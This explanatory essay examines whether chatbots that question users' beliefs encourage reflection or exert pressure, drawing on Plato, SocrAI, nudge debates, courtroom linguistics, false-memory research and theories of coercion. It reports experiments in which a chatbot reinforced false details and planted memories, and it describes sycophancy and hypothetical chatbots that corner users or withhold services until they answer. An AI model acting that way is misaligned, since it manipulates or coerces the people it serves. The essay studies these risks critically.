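# Chatbots that question their users' beliefs: encouraging reflection and compelling it

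## What is a chatbot that questions its users' beliefs, and why build one?

A questioning chatbot is a conversational AI system that asks users about their beliefs, values or reasons so that they examine them. It leaves the answering to the user, unlike an ordinary chatbot. The method comes from Socrates, the Athenian philosopher of the fifth century BC who asked people to explain what they claimed to know. The motive for building one is more recent. Some philosophers fear that people who let machines decide for them will lose the habit of judging for themselves, and they think a questioning chatbot would do less damage to that habit.

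Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a roast lamb recipe, and the chatbot asks her what she thinks she owes to animals. She may never have considered the question and may be glad afterwards that she did, but she only wanted to cook dinner. It is hard to say without knowing more whether the chatbot helped her or overstepped. A useful place to start is Socrates, who made this kind of question famous.

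### Socrates, the general and the midwife

The Socratic method examines a person's beliefs through questions that the person must answer. Plato, Socrates' pupil, wrote dialogues that show the method at work. The *Laches*, available in English from the online library Perseus, contains a short example. Socrates asks Laches, an Athenian general, what courage is. Laches thinks the question is easy and answers that a man is courageous if he stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates mentions the Scythian horsemen, who fight while retreating, and asks what all cases of courage have in common. Laches then answers that courage is a certain endurance of the soul.

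Socrates now gets Laches to agree that courage is among the noblest qualities, and that endurance joined with folly does harm and so is not noble. Then he describes a soldier who holds out because he has worked out that help is coming, that the enemy are fewer and weaker, and that he has the better ground. Laches says that a man in the opposing army who stands up to this soldier is braver, but he also has to grant that the opponent's endurance is more foolish.

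This part of the method, drawing out a contradiction among the answerer's own statements, is called elenchus, Greek for "refutation" or "cross-examination." Laches has committed himself to three claims: courage is always noble, foolish endurance never is, and the outmatched soldier's foolish endurance is courage. These cannot all be true, but the contradiction doesn't show which is false. Laches could resolve it by deciding that the well-prepared soldier was the brave one after all. Scholars still disagree about whether Socrates thought he had disproved his partners' definitions or only their claim to know.

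This questioning leaves Socrates' partners puzzled, a state called *aporia* in Greek. Laches, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1924), is vexed because he feels that he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words. Meno takes it worse in the *Meno*, also on Perseus. He compares Socrates to the torpedo, a fish that numbs whoever touches it, and complains that he has made many good speeches about virtue but now cannot produce one.

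Socrates defends his questioning later in the same dialogue, in a passage on the related site Perseids. He has been questioning a boy who felt sure that a square of twice the area must have sides twice as long. The boy now sees that he was wrong but does not know the right answer. Socrates argues that the shock did him good, since nobody looks for what he believes he already has. The argument is convincing for geometry, where the question has a correct answer, but less clearly so for courage, which the *Laches* ends without defining.

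Plato's *Theaetetus*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1921, contains a gentler picture of the same activity. Socrates says that his mother was a midwife and that he practises her art on minds. Like Greek midwives, who were past childbearing, he is barren. He has no wisdom of his own and can only help other people deliver theirs. People reproach him for questioning everybody and never answering, and he accepts this. But he also says that the greatest thing about his art is its power to test whether a young man's thought is genuine or "a mere image, an imposture", which gives him a good deal of power over the person he questions.

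Unlike the woman with the lamb, Socrates' partners at least knew what to expect. Before the talk turns to courage, a second general, Nicias, warns the company that anyone who converses with Socrates ends up giving an account of his own life, and that Socrates will not let him go until he has tested it thoroughly (the passage is also on Perseus). Nicias says he enjoys this. Laches, whom Socrates has never questioned, invites him to refute him as much as he pleases.

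### SocrAI

Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, devised the best-developed proposal for a Socratic machine with Jan Deckers. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, expanded the design and named it SocrAI. The proposal is part of a debate about moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. Others had suggested drugs that strengthen altruism, or machines that overrule human decisions. Lara objects that nearly all the other proposals neglect autonomy.

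People are autonomous when they govern their lives and beliefs by their own assessment of reasons. On Lara's account, they must endorse their values after some rational consideration and have the confidence and self-control to act on them. A pill that made people kinder would bypass that consideration, and Lara argues that a machine that told them what to do would too.

A session with SocrAI starts with the user saying what she would do about a moral problem and why. The program then looks for faults in her reasons and turns each one into a question. If the cook said that eating lamb is fine because sheep feel no pain, the program would check the claim against the evidence and ask whether she knows that it has no scientific basis. If she said that eating meat is natural, it would ask what she means by "natural" and whether she is aware of the word's other meanings. If she also said that a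 neighbour was wrong to kick his dog because animals can suffer, the program would check her logic and ask how her two judgements fit together. She can answer by explaining why the apparent mistake is not a mistake, or she can revise her view.

Lara would have the system monitor the user's body and surroundings for things that distort judgement, such as lack of sleep, noise, heat and the time since her last meal. It would explain the positions of the main ethical theories to her and point out where her view differs from common opinion. He also wants virtual reality to show her a situation from another person's perspective, so that she can understand what that person thinks and feels, though she need not sympathise. Once she had decided what to do, the system would advise her on how to do it.

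SocrAI never tells the user what is right. Its standards are formal criteria for how a person reasons, including consistency and attention to evidence, and not for what she concludes. Lara holds that this keeps the system neutral between moral outlooks, but this is disputed. The user speaks first, giving her provisional answer, and has the last word.

The ethical adviser proposed by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen shows most clearly how SocrAI differs from an assistant that gives verdicts. It is also the rival that Lara treats most kindly. The user picks values from a list and ranks them, and the program recommends whatever fits the ranking. Our cook might put family tradition first, health second and the welfare of animals third, and the adviser would tell her to go ahead with the lamb. SocrAI would ask her why animals came third. Lara grants that the adviser works from the user's own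 values and that she may reject its advice. But he objects that she need not understand how the advice follows from those values, so without the adviser she would decide just as she did before. Nothing prompts her to reconsider the ranking, either. Savulescu and Maslen concede that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

The objection is a good one, but it compares a known weakness of one imaginary machine with the hoped-for strength of another. Lara finds it "foreseeable" that users trained in this kind of dialogue will come to reason well without help, but he has no trial to support this. He also admits that many users will find the experience unpleasant, and that those willing to go through it will already share, to some extent, the Socratic belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. It is therefore rather surprising that he describes the user as "compelled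 to reflect" on her starting values by the interactive process. He probably means only that a person who stays in the conversation cannot remain passive, as she could with a pill or an adviser. Still, he presents the compulsion as a merit of the design without explaining how it fits with self-determination, on which his article's whole case rests.

SocrAI was a design on paper. Jon Rueda, who works on the idea at Granada, said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that nobody had developed it commercially, though some companies had approached Lara. In 2021, Lara's main technical worry was that virtual assistants often missed what people implied, which made talking to them slow and sometimes useless. Language models have since removed that obstacle. Anyone can now get a rough SocrAI by telling a general-purpose chatbot to ask questions and withhold its opinion, but it will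 lack some of Lara's precautions. He wanted an assistant that had no human or animal shape and didn't imitate the user's emotions, because he feared that attachment would make people dependent, or easy for a malicious designer to manipulate.

An early program for teaching ethics presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. It repeatedly asked students whether they would grant his wish, and between questions showed them interviews with his mother, lawyer and doctor that might change their minds. The most similar tools in wide use today are study modes, such as those in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude (learning mode) and Google's Gemini (guided learning). These lead students through a problem with questions and hints, where the ordinary chatbot would give the solution. Students choose to turn these modes on, and their homework usually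 has a right answer. Both conditions set study modes apart from chatbots that question users' values uninvited, and the companies have their own rules about moralising to users.

### Koralus on steering and inquiry

Lara would build a questioner to improve the person who uses it, while Philipp Koralus, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, is concerned with whole societies. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma. Modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle, so they will need AI to help them choose, and those who refuse its help will become ineffective. But if the AI frames their choices for them, the priorities that determine where they end up will no longer be their own, a prospect Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

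His model for the danger is the nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that makes one response more likely without removing any options. For example, an employer who enrols all staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out is nudging them to save.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, defends them partly by arguing that they are unavoidable, because somebody has to set the default and every choice is framed in some way. Koralus replies that this stretches the word "nudge". Cities always have a layout, but many old ones grew without a planner, and it would be odd to conclude from the existence of streets that urban planning is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers the same defence more bluntly. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that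 does not entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door.

Koralus thinks nudging changes in character when AI does it at scale. An AI can fit each nudge to one person, so people lose the shared experience they would need to object. Everyone can see a warning label on sugary drinks and argue about it in public, but if my assistant warns me and yours doesn't warn you, we have no shared warning to discuss. AI can also extend nudging from a few forms and cafeteria shelves to any decision a person makes with its help. And because people discover part of what they value while deciding, an AI that is always involved may come to shape the standards by which they judge it.

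Koralus's deepest worry is about learning. He argues that markets and science correct their mistakes because many people try different things and respond to what happens, with nobody in charge of the result. A nudge always depends on somebody's model of how the world works. The pension default suits present conditions, but conditions change, and employees who have never had to think about retirement will find it hard to notice. If one model shapes the decisions of millions of people, they have fewer chances to find out where it is wrong.

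Koralus cites research that finds no remaining evidence that nudges work after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. He uses it against the idea that clever framing can steer any choice, but it also counts against his own alarm. If ordinary nudges do very little, then personalisation and reach must make them much more effective, and he has arguments for that but no measurements. His point about learning holds up better, since a default can stop people from thinking about pensions whether or not it changes how much they save.

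Koralus proposes open inquiry as the remedy. He claims that a question can change someone's mind and leave the new view fully hers, whoever asked it. In his example from introductory philosophy, I believe that knowledge is justified true belief, and you ask me about a man who looks at his stopped watch at noon, sees that it reads noon, and believes it. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet most people who consider the case deny that he knows the time. They give up the definition by their own judgement, even though someone else asked the question. Koralus explains this by saying that people reason towards judgements that further questioning would not change, a state he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning). A question that helps a person towards such judgements supports her autonomy. A banner on a food delivery app announcing what is most popular today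 undermines it if it makes a hurried customer choose from fear of missing out, because she would not keep that reason on reflection.

Koralus says that asking questions does not guarantee any of this, since manipulative rhetoric can also take the form of questions and a sophist can look much like a philosopher. The questioner must actually be aiming at the other person's equilibrium. His model is a good philosophy tutor, whose views guide which questions come up, but who is content if the student answers differently and never learns what the tutor thinks.

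Koralus also limits the questions that a person has to face, because taking on every possible question would end in paralysis. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to wonder whether they would like the people at another table more. The woman with the lamb might make a similar reply to the chatbot. Perhaps anyone who cooks meat ought to be able to face the question of what they owe to animals, but perhaps she may leave it alone on a weekday evening. Koralus would let communities of inquirers work out over time which questions matter, and let each user choose which communities to join. Unless she has chosen one that asks about animals, his account doesn't settle whether she has to face the question.

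### Back to the lamb

In the simplest version of the example, an adult asks a chatbot for a roast lamb recipe, and the chatbot asks what she thinks she owes to animals. She has not mentioned ethics, and there is no sign of what will happen if she ignores the question. Judging the example requires three more terms.

Coercion is getting someone to do something by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. A robber's "Your money or your life" is the standard example of such a threat. Kiener, in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, counts imprisonment as coercion by force.

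Manipulation is influence that works by concealment or by exploiting a weakness. Its exact definition is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Paternalism is intervening in someone's affairs for their own good, without regard to their will or out of distrust of their judgement. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare the patient worry is acting paternalistically.

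The plain question about animals doesn't seem coercive, and it hides nothing obvious. It may be a nudge, but one of a kind Lara approves of, since he thinks that prompting people to reflect can preserve or even increase their autonomy. Whether it is paternalistic depends on why the designers included it. But small changes to the exchange will change these judgments. The chatbot might give the recipe and add the question underneath, where the user can skip it, or it might withhold the recipe until she replies. It might ask whether she doesn't feel sorry for the lamb. It might have kept a record of her grief when her dog died and use it to decide when to ask. The company behind it might sell meat substitutes. Or she might have told the chatbot that morning to challenge her whenever she planned to cook meat, and could then reasonably complain if it simply gave her the recipe.

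## How can a question put pressure on the person who answers it?

Asking the woman whether she doesn't feel sorry for the lamb looks like the smallest of these changes to the exchange, since only the wording differs. But she would probably find it harder to say no to that question than to dismiss the plain one about what she owes to animals. Most research on this kind of pressure comes from courtrooms, where lawyers choose their questions for effect and the court records every answer.

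### What every question does

A question creates an expectation that the person asked will answer it. If someone tells you that sheep feel pain, you can nod and change the subject, but if she asks you whether they do, silence will look rude or evasive. In court, a judge can order a witness who dodges a question to answer it. A chatbot has no such authority, so a user who wants a recipe can respond to its question with "just the recipe, please" with little consequence, unless the chatbot withholds the recipe until she answers.

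Questions also set the topic. Seuren (2018), in *Questioning in Court*, studied how lawyers questioned their own witnesses at George Zimmerman's 2013 trial over the shooting of Trayvon Martin. Seuren argues that every question sets an agenda, made up of a subject and a type of reply. The conversation was about dinner until the chatbot asked about animals. Now any reply the woman gives, even "I don't care", is about ethics. The effect builds over a long exchange, because one side picks every subject and the other only responds.

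A question can also exert pressure through its presuppositions, the claims it takes for granted. "What do you think you owe to animals?" assumes that the user owes them something. A user who answers "kindness" accepts this, and one who answers "not much" still more or less accepts it. To reject the assumption, the user has to object to the question instead of answering it, which takes more effort and may sound evasive.

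*Control and resistance* (Levit, 2024) gives an example from the same trial. Rachel Jeantel, a friend of Martin's who had been on the phone with him shortly before he died, was testifying for the prosecution when the defence lawyer asked her about something she had done: "Is that because you lied about your age?" Jeantel replied that the other person hadn't known her age and had taken her for a minor. She addressed the reason but didn't challenge the word "lied".

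Finally, a question limits which replies fit. "What happened?" invites a story, while "Did he hit you?" invites a yes or no. Linguists call this effect "control", and several have ranked question forms by how much control they exert.

### Seven ways to ask about the lamb

Woodbury published one such ranking in 1984, and Dawn Archer adapted it in 2005 for a book on English courtrooms of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. *A question of control?* (Mortensen, 2020) sets out Archer's version, which ranks seven forms of question from least to most controlling. The chatbot could ask the woman its question in any of these forms.

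| Step | Form | The chatbot's question | Reply that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broad what-question | What do you think you owe to animals? | Anything |
| 2 | Narrow what-question | Which animals do you owe something to? | A particular item |
| 3 | Alternative | Do you owe animals a painless death, or no death at all? | One of the two |
| 4 | Yes/no question | Do you owe animals something? | Yes or no |
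| 5 | Negative yes/no question | Don't you owe animals something? | The answer the questioner anticipates |
| 6 | Statement | You owe animals something? | Agreement |
| 7 | Tagged statement | You owe animals something, don't you? | Agreement |

The woman can still say no to the tagged statement, but she would then be contradicting the chatbot, whereas saying no to the yes/no question would only give it information. Seuren notes that some small words bias a yes/no question towards no, and "anything" is one of them, so "Do you owe animals anything?" is a little easier to say no to than the version in the table.

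The ranking is based on grammar and does not account for what a question presupposes. The broad what-question, at the bottom of the scale, already assumes that the woman owes animals something, whereas the yes/no question leaves that open. A chatbot restricted to broad, open questions could therefore still steer its users.

### Do statements coerce?

Brenda Danet and Bryna Bogoch, who studied American courtrooms, argued in 1980 that questions in the form of a statement are the most coercive kind. In cross-examination, when a lawyer questions the other side's witness, they also found these questions combative, "since they assert more than they ask". A witness who is asked "You did it, didn't you?" hears a finished sentence and has only to agree to it. R. Dunstan objected in the same journal that year that they had assumed a simple link between grammar and coercion, which does not hold when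 one looks at how people respond to the different forms.

Mortensen's data give Dunstan some support. Mortensen classified 780 questions from one American criminal trial and three Danish ones. If statements restricted people's answers, witnesses should have given shorter answers in the courts that used more of them. Plain statements made up 28% of the Danish questions and 11% of the American ones, yet the Danish witnesses spoke 32 words per question and the American witnesses fewer than 13.

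The American lawyers never used a plain statement as a question to their own side's witnesses, but statements made up 27% of their questions in cross-examination. The Danish lawyers used them for 25% of questions to their own side's witnesses and 32% in cross-examination, so they talked to friendly and hostile witnesses in much the same way. Mortensen explains that the Danish lawyers mostly use statements to check that they have understood, as people do in ordinary conversation. His comparison is rough, because he ran no significance tests and his American data come from a single trial. He points out that in other American trials, statements made up about 10% of the questions to friendly witnesses. He also thinks that a plain statement in Danish nearly always refers back to something already said, while in English it can bring in something new.

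That difference between old and new information seems to matter more than the grammar. In the Zimmerman trial, Seuren found, lawyers questioning their own witnesses used statements to confirm what a witness had already said, and yes/no questions to raise anything new. One prosecutor said to a witness, "and then you heard a shot", before she had testified to hearing one. He interrupted her answer, apologised, and asked her to tell the court what she had heard. The same words would have been harmless if she had already mentioned the shot. The form of the question did have a modest effect of its own, as witnesses gave a bare yes or no to 86% of the statements and 76% of the yes/no questions.

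Jeantel's testimony shows how much a witness can push back. Levit sorted 1,231 pairs of questions and answers from it. When the defence cross-examined her, 57% of the questions were untagged statements, and she resisted in 24.5% of her answers, most often by correcting the lawyer. She resisted in only 5.8% of her answers to the prosecutor, for whom she was testifying. Levit observes that most of her resistance to the defence came after questions that only asked her to confirm something, and takes it to be a response to the control those questions exert. But such questions made up most of the cross-examination, and Jeantel resisted them at no higher a rate than the others. Her resistance differed much more between the two lawyers. She was only one witness, but her case fits Dunstan's view better than Danet and Bogoch's.

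Mortensen concludes that linguists should distinguish control from coercion. A question's control is how far its form limits the replies that fit. Coercion implies that the person answering is unwilling, so it also depends on who is asking, about what, and in what setting. If the woman has just told the chatbot that she owes animals something, "So you owe them something?" limits her replies considerably without coercing her. Philosophers use "coercion" even more narrowly, only for cases that involve force or a threat.

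In Mortensen's most useful example, a witness doesn't notice the pressure. A Danish defence lawyer read out a police report of the man's statement and asked whether he had said it. The man answered that he didn't believe he had. "You don't believe in that," the lawyer said, which turned a cautious doubt about the wording into a stubborn attitude. The man said no and offered his own version. The lawyer then said he could deduce that the policeman must have written it down wrong, and the man agreed. He had now accused the police of a mistake, in words the lawyer had chosen. Mortensen thinks that statements lure people in this way more than they force them, because they present new claims as things the person has already granted.

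This matters for a questioning chatbot because it has to restate what its users have said to show them a contradiction. In the account of SocrAI, the cook thought her neighbour was wrong to kick his dog because animals can suffer. A chatbot might reply, "So you believe that causing suffering to animals is wrong." She didn't quite say that, and she may think only that causing it for no reason is wrong. But the reply sounds like a summary, and if she doesn't correct it, the chatbot can treat it as her belief in the next question.

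### Led astray a little at a time

The continuum scores each question separately, so it doesn't measure the combined effect of a series of questions. Adeimantus, Plato's brother, complains about this effect in the sixth book of the *Republic*, after Socrates has argued by question and answer that philosophers should rule. Adeimantus says that nobody could contradict Socrates, but that his listeners think the argument leads them a little astray at each question because they have little practice at this kind of discussion. The small errors add up until they contradict what they said at the start. He compares them to weak draughts players whom an expert slowly shuts in until they have no move left. The listeners run out of replies, but they don't think this makes the conclusion true. Socrates goes on to discuss why philosophers have a bad name and doesn't defend his method against the charge.

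A chatbot could corner the woman with the lamb with five ordinary yes/no questions from the middle of the scale. "Do you have a dog?" "Would it be wrong to kill him for his meat?" "Is that because he can feel, and enjoys being alive?" "Do sheep feel, and enjoy being alive?" "Then is it wrong to kill a sheep for its meat?" She can easily say yes to the first four, but those answers make it hard for her to say no to the fifth.

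If any question misleads her, it is the one about her reason. The dog's feelings may be only part of why she would not have him killed. He also trusts her, and she loves him. The chatbot offers her one reason, and she accepts it because it is true, though incomplete. When that answer counts against her two questions later, she may not see that it is the one to take back.

She could get into the same difficulty without making any mistake. Suppose an argument needs ten premises, she is 90% sure of each, and her doubts about them are independent. She is right to say yes to each one. But the probability that all ten are true is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰), so she may reasonably doubt the conclusion. If she can answer only yes or no, the conversation leaves out her small doubts about each premise and how much they add up.

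Still, people also feel shut in when someone has refuted them fairly, and some of Socrates' listeners may simply have disliked the conclusion of a good argument. Much depends on whether they can go back and change an earlier answer. Laches was free to drop any of his three claims about courage. A chatbot gives the woman the same chance if it lists her answers and asks which she would now change, but it makes changing them harder if it presses on to its conclusion.

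In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who is trying to double the area of a square. Socrates insists that he is only asking and never teaching, but his questions score high on the continuum, at least in English. Greek has small words that invite a yes, which translators render with tags and negatives. Socrates never asks the boy a broad what-question. The questions that leave the boy the most freedom are narrow ones (step 2), such as how long the side of the doubled square will be. The original square has sides of two feet, and the boy wrongly guesses four feet, then three.

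Once the boy has admitted that he doesn't know, Socrates adds three more squares to the drawing and asks, the figure was supposed to be only twice as big, wasn't it (step 7)? He points to a line running from corner to corner and asks whether it cuts each square in half (step 4). When he asks how large the space inside these lines is (step 2), the boy says that he doesn't understand. Socrates then asks a narrower question: haven't the lines cut off half of each square (step 5)? After that the boy only has to count, and he finds that the space is eight square feet, double the original. Socrates ends by stating that the experts call this line the diagonal, so according to the boy, the square on the diagonal has twice the area (step 6). The boy agrees.

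The solution depends on the diagonal, which the boy never suggests. Socrates introduces it in a yes/no question and then credits the boy with the theorem, rather as the Danish lawyer credited the witness with blaming the policeman. When Socrates asks Meno whether the boy has given any opinion that was not his own, Meno generously says no. But the boy wasn't merely saying what Socrates wanted to hear, since he made two guesses of his own and said so when he was lost. He could also check each step against the drawing, so he might have noticed if Socrates had pointed to the wrong line. The woman has nothing similar to check when she answers questions about her duties to animals.

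### Questions that change what people remember

Eyewitnesses are somewhere between the boy and the woman, because there is a fact about what they saw but they can no longer check it. Experimenters who have a film of the event can measure how far a question has moved a witness's answer from the truth.

Most of this research descends from an experiment by Loftus and Palmer (1974), reported in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going when they hit each other. For some students they replaced "hit" with another verb. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed into", 39.3 with "collided with", 38.1 with "bumped into", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The real speeds, known for four of the films, made hardly any difference. Students' estimates averaged 37.7 miles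 per hour for a crash at 20 and 36.1 for one of the two crashes at 40.

The students who heard "smashed" may have guessed higher speeds because they were unsure, or the verb may have changed their memory of the crash. To find out, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 other students a film of a crash. They asked 50 of them about the speed with "smashed" and 50 with "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film had shown none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. Among students who had given similar speeds, those who heard "smashed" were still more likely to report glass, so the verb had done more than raise their estimates. Loftus and Palmer proposed that the word had merged with the memory of the film. Some students may instead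 have inferred the glass from a crash they now thought of as violent. Either way, one word in a question affected answers a week later, though about two thirds of the students who heard "smashed" correctly said they had seen no glass.

"About how fast were the cars going when they smashed into each other?" is a narrow what-question, the second least controlling form on the continuum. Students could name any speed, but the question presupposed that the cars had "smashed" into each other, a false suggestion that can't be detected from the question's grammar.

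Loftus later asked whether suggestion could create memories of entire events. In a 1995 study, she and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to persuade people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. This is more controversial than the finding that questions can alter details, for which the evidence is older and stronger. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025), which re-examines data from a replication of the mall study, disputes how easily suggestion can create such memories.

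Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, tested the idea with chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four equal groups. One group was not questioned before the memory test. Another filled in an online form with 25 yes/no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, so answering either yes or no meant accepting that there was a car. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a script. The last group got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm answers that fitted the false details, and often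 to elaborate on them.

In the memory test, the share of the five false details that people accepted was 10.8% among those who had faced no questioning, 21.6% among those who had filled in the form, 26.8% among those with the scripted chatbot, and 36.4% among those with the commenting chatbot. The difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could have been due to chance. So asking a leading question through a chatbot had no clear effect beyond that of the question itself, and the further increase came from what the commenting chatbot said afterwards. One participant wrote that they weren't sure there had been a robber with a tattoo, and in fact neither robber had one. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

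A week later, the people who had talked to the commenting chatbot still accepted 36.8% of the false details. The rate in the group without questioning had risen to 20.4%, so the gap had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16. The design was also harsher than most real conversations, because participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot with access to evidence, and the chatbot was instructed to reinforce falsehoods. But chatbots often agree with their users without being instructed to, a tendency called sycophancy, which Chan and colleagues consider critical to the effect. If the woman says tentatively that she supposes animals have rights, and the chatbot calls this a thoughtful point and builds its next question on it, she may become surer of it. Changes in opinion are separate from changes in memory, and other experiments test whether questioning changes opinions in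 this way.

Later studies have moved from questions to false statements. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read a news article and then read an AI summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot, or do neither. Some summaries and some chatbots included false details. People who had talked to a misleading chatbot had the most false memories, more than those who had read a misleading summary. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports no clear difference between reading a misleading summary and reading none, though each group had only 36 people. But Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading AI summaries of a video cut witnesses' accuracy from 84% to 45%, without an interviewer. Leading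 questions, which look like requests for information, are evidently one of several ways that false information can get into memory.

Other experiments suggest that a chatbot can question people without doing this. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 78 children aged six to eight watched a video of behaviour that someone might mistake for abuse in another setting. Then either an untrained adult questioned them or a researcher read out questions that ChatGPT composed during the interview. Guidelines for interviewing children rank questions much as the continuum does. They recommend open invitations such as "Tell me everything that happened" and warn against suggestive questions such as "He hit you, didn't he?" The recommended questions drew more correct information from the children, whether an adult or ChatGPT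 had composed them.

ChatGPT used the same proportion of recommended questions as the adults did and got less false information in total. It seems to have done better mainly because it asked fewer questions, since the amount of false information per question was about the same. The adults followed up more on what the children said, as a conscientious questioner would, and each further question was another chance to elicit false information.

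Questioning can even protect a memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people witnessed a staged event and then gave a first account to a chatbot, a human interviewer, or no one. A week later, a person interviewed all of them face to face. Those who had given a first account, whether to the chatbot or the human, remembered more and made fewer mistakes. The researchers had managed the chatbot's questions carefully, and they recommend using it to support skilled interviewers rather than replace them.

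## Can questioning by a chatbot amount to coercion?

A leading question can alter a person's memory without forcing her to do anything. Coercion requires force or a threat, and a chatbot can't use physical force. It can't stop a user who wants a lamb recipe from closing the window and opening a cookbook, so it could coerce her only by threatening her. Asking a question isn't in itself a threat, but the chatbot can attach a condition to it, such as withholding the recipe until she replies.

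### Threats, offers and the baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick shaped the modern debate with his 1969 essay "Coercion". *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) places the vast majority of later accounts in the same line of thinking. Roughly, Nozick holds that a robber coerces you into handing over your wallet if he tries to get it by threatening you with some consequence for keeping it, the threat makes keeping it substantially less attractive, and you hand it over at least partly to avoid the consequence. If you keep the wallet and he shoots you, he has wronged you, but he hasn't coerced you into giving it up.

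The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a threat. "Paint my fence and I'll pay you £50" and "Paint my fence or I'll burn yours" both make a consequence depend on what you do. Nozick compares each proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than the baseline, and an offer if accepting it would leave you better off. Because an offer adds to your options, Nozick thinks it doesn't normally coerce you.

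In one of his examples, a dealer sells an addict drugs every day for money. One morning the dealer says he will hand them over only if the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat to withhold the drugs, because the addict expected to buy them as usual. If the usual dealer were in jail and a stranger made the same proposal, it would be an offer.

"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and these sometimes differ. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick would use whichever baseline the person who receives the proposal prefers, which makes both the slave owner's proposal and the dealer's a threat.

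In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer relies much more on morality. He holds that a proposal is coercive only if the person making it has no right to make it and the person receiving it has no reasonable alternative to giving in. He measures "worse off" mainly against what the recipient has a right to, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he finds several baselines useful and chooses between them depending on what is at issue.

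Other philosophers think that severe pressure is enough for coercion, even if it comes from an offer. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described a mother whose child will die without an expensive operation, and a millionaire who will pay for it if she becomes his mistress. He owes her nothing, and he gives her an option she lacked, but Feinberg still says that he coerces her. Harry Frankfurt says that such an offer is coercive only if the recipient depends on the person making it and that person exploits the dependence.

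### The recipe behind a question

In the mildest version of the example, the chatbot gives the recipe and puts its question underneath. Nothing happens to the woman if she ignores the question, so she faces no threat and no severe pressure. This would still be true if the chatbot added that people who never think about such things often regret it later. Nozick distinguishes threats from warnings, which describe a consequence that the speaker won't bring about to get his way.

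Now suppose the chatbot replies that it will give her the recipe once she has told it what she owes to animals. By Nozick's test, whether this is a threat or an offer depends largely on the chatbot's past behaviour. If it has given her recipes on request for a year, she expects one today, so the new condition is a threat to withhold it. If she has opened an ethical cooking app that asks a question before every recipe, the same reply is an offer.

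Frankfurt found a weakness in this test. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but he is only making them a less attractive offer. The company behind the chatbot could likewise argue that it is only making a less attractive offer when it requires users to answer a question before they get a recipe, even though it used to provide recipes without that condition.

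The merchant's case is easier for Wertheimer because the customers never had a right to the old price. Whether the woman has a right to her recipe depends on what she and the company agreed. If she pays for a recipe service that never mentioned questions, the company owes her the recipe. If she uses a free chatbot, the company may owe her very little. If she told the chatbot that morning to challenge her whenever she planned to cook meat, it is doing what she asked by questioning her, at least until she tells it to stop.

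But even when the condition is a threat, it hardly coerces her. She can type "nothing" and get the recipe, or ask another chatbot. Nozick requires the threat to make refusing substantially less attractive, and Wertheimer requires that she have no reasonable alternative. Losing one source of lamb recipes meets neither requirement. If she is a paying customer, the company has broken its agreement with her, which is a more ordinary wrong than coercion.

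### When there is nowhere else to go

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar distinction in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). A famous painter who charges more for a portrait than I want to pay isn't coercing me, because I can live without the portrait. But the owner of the only spring in an oasis can coerce the people who live there, because they need its water to survive.

A recipe chatbot is like the painter, but a chatbot that has replaced the staff of a welfare office is more like the spring. Suppose someone applies there for help with buying food, and the chatbot won't open the form until she explains what she thinks she owes to the taxpayers. The law entitles her to apply without explaining anything, and if she refuses, she may not eat properly that week. That would leave her worse off than she expected to be and than she has a right to be. The office is also using her dependence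 on it to get an answer. Nozick, Wertheimer, Feinberg and Frankfurt could all agree that this is coercion, even though the question is polite and comes from the least controlling end of the continuum of question forms.

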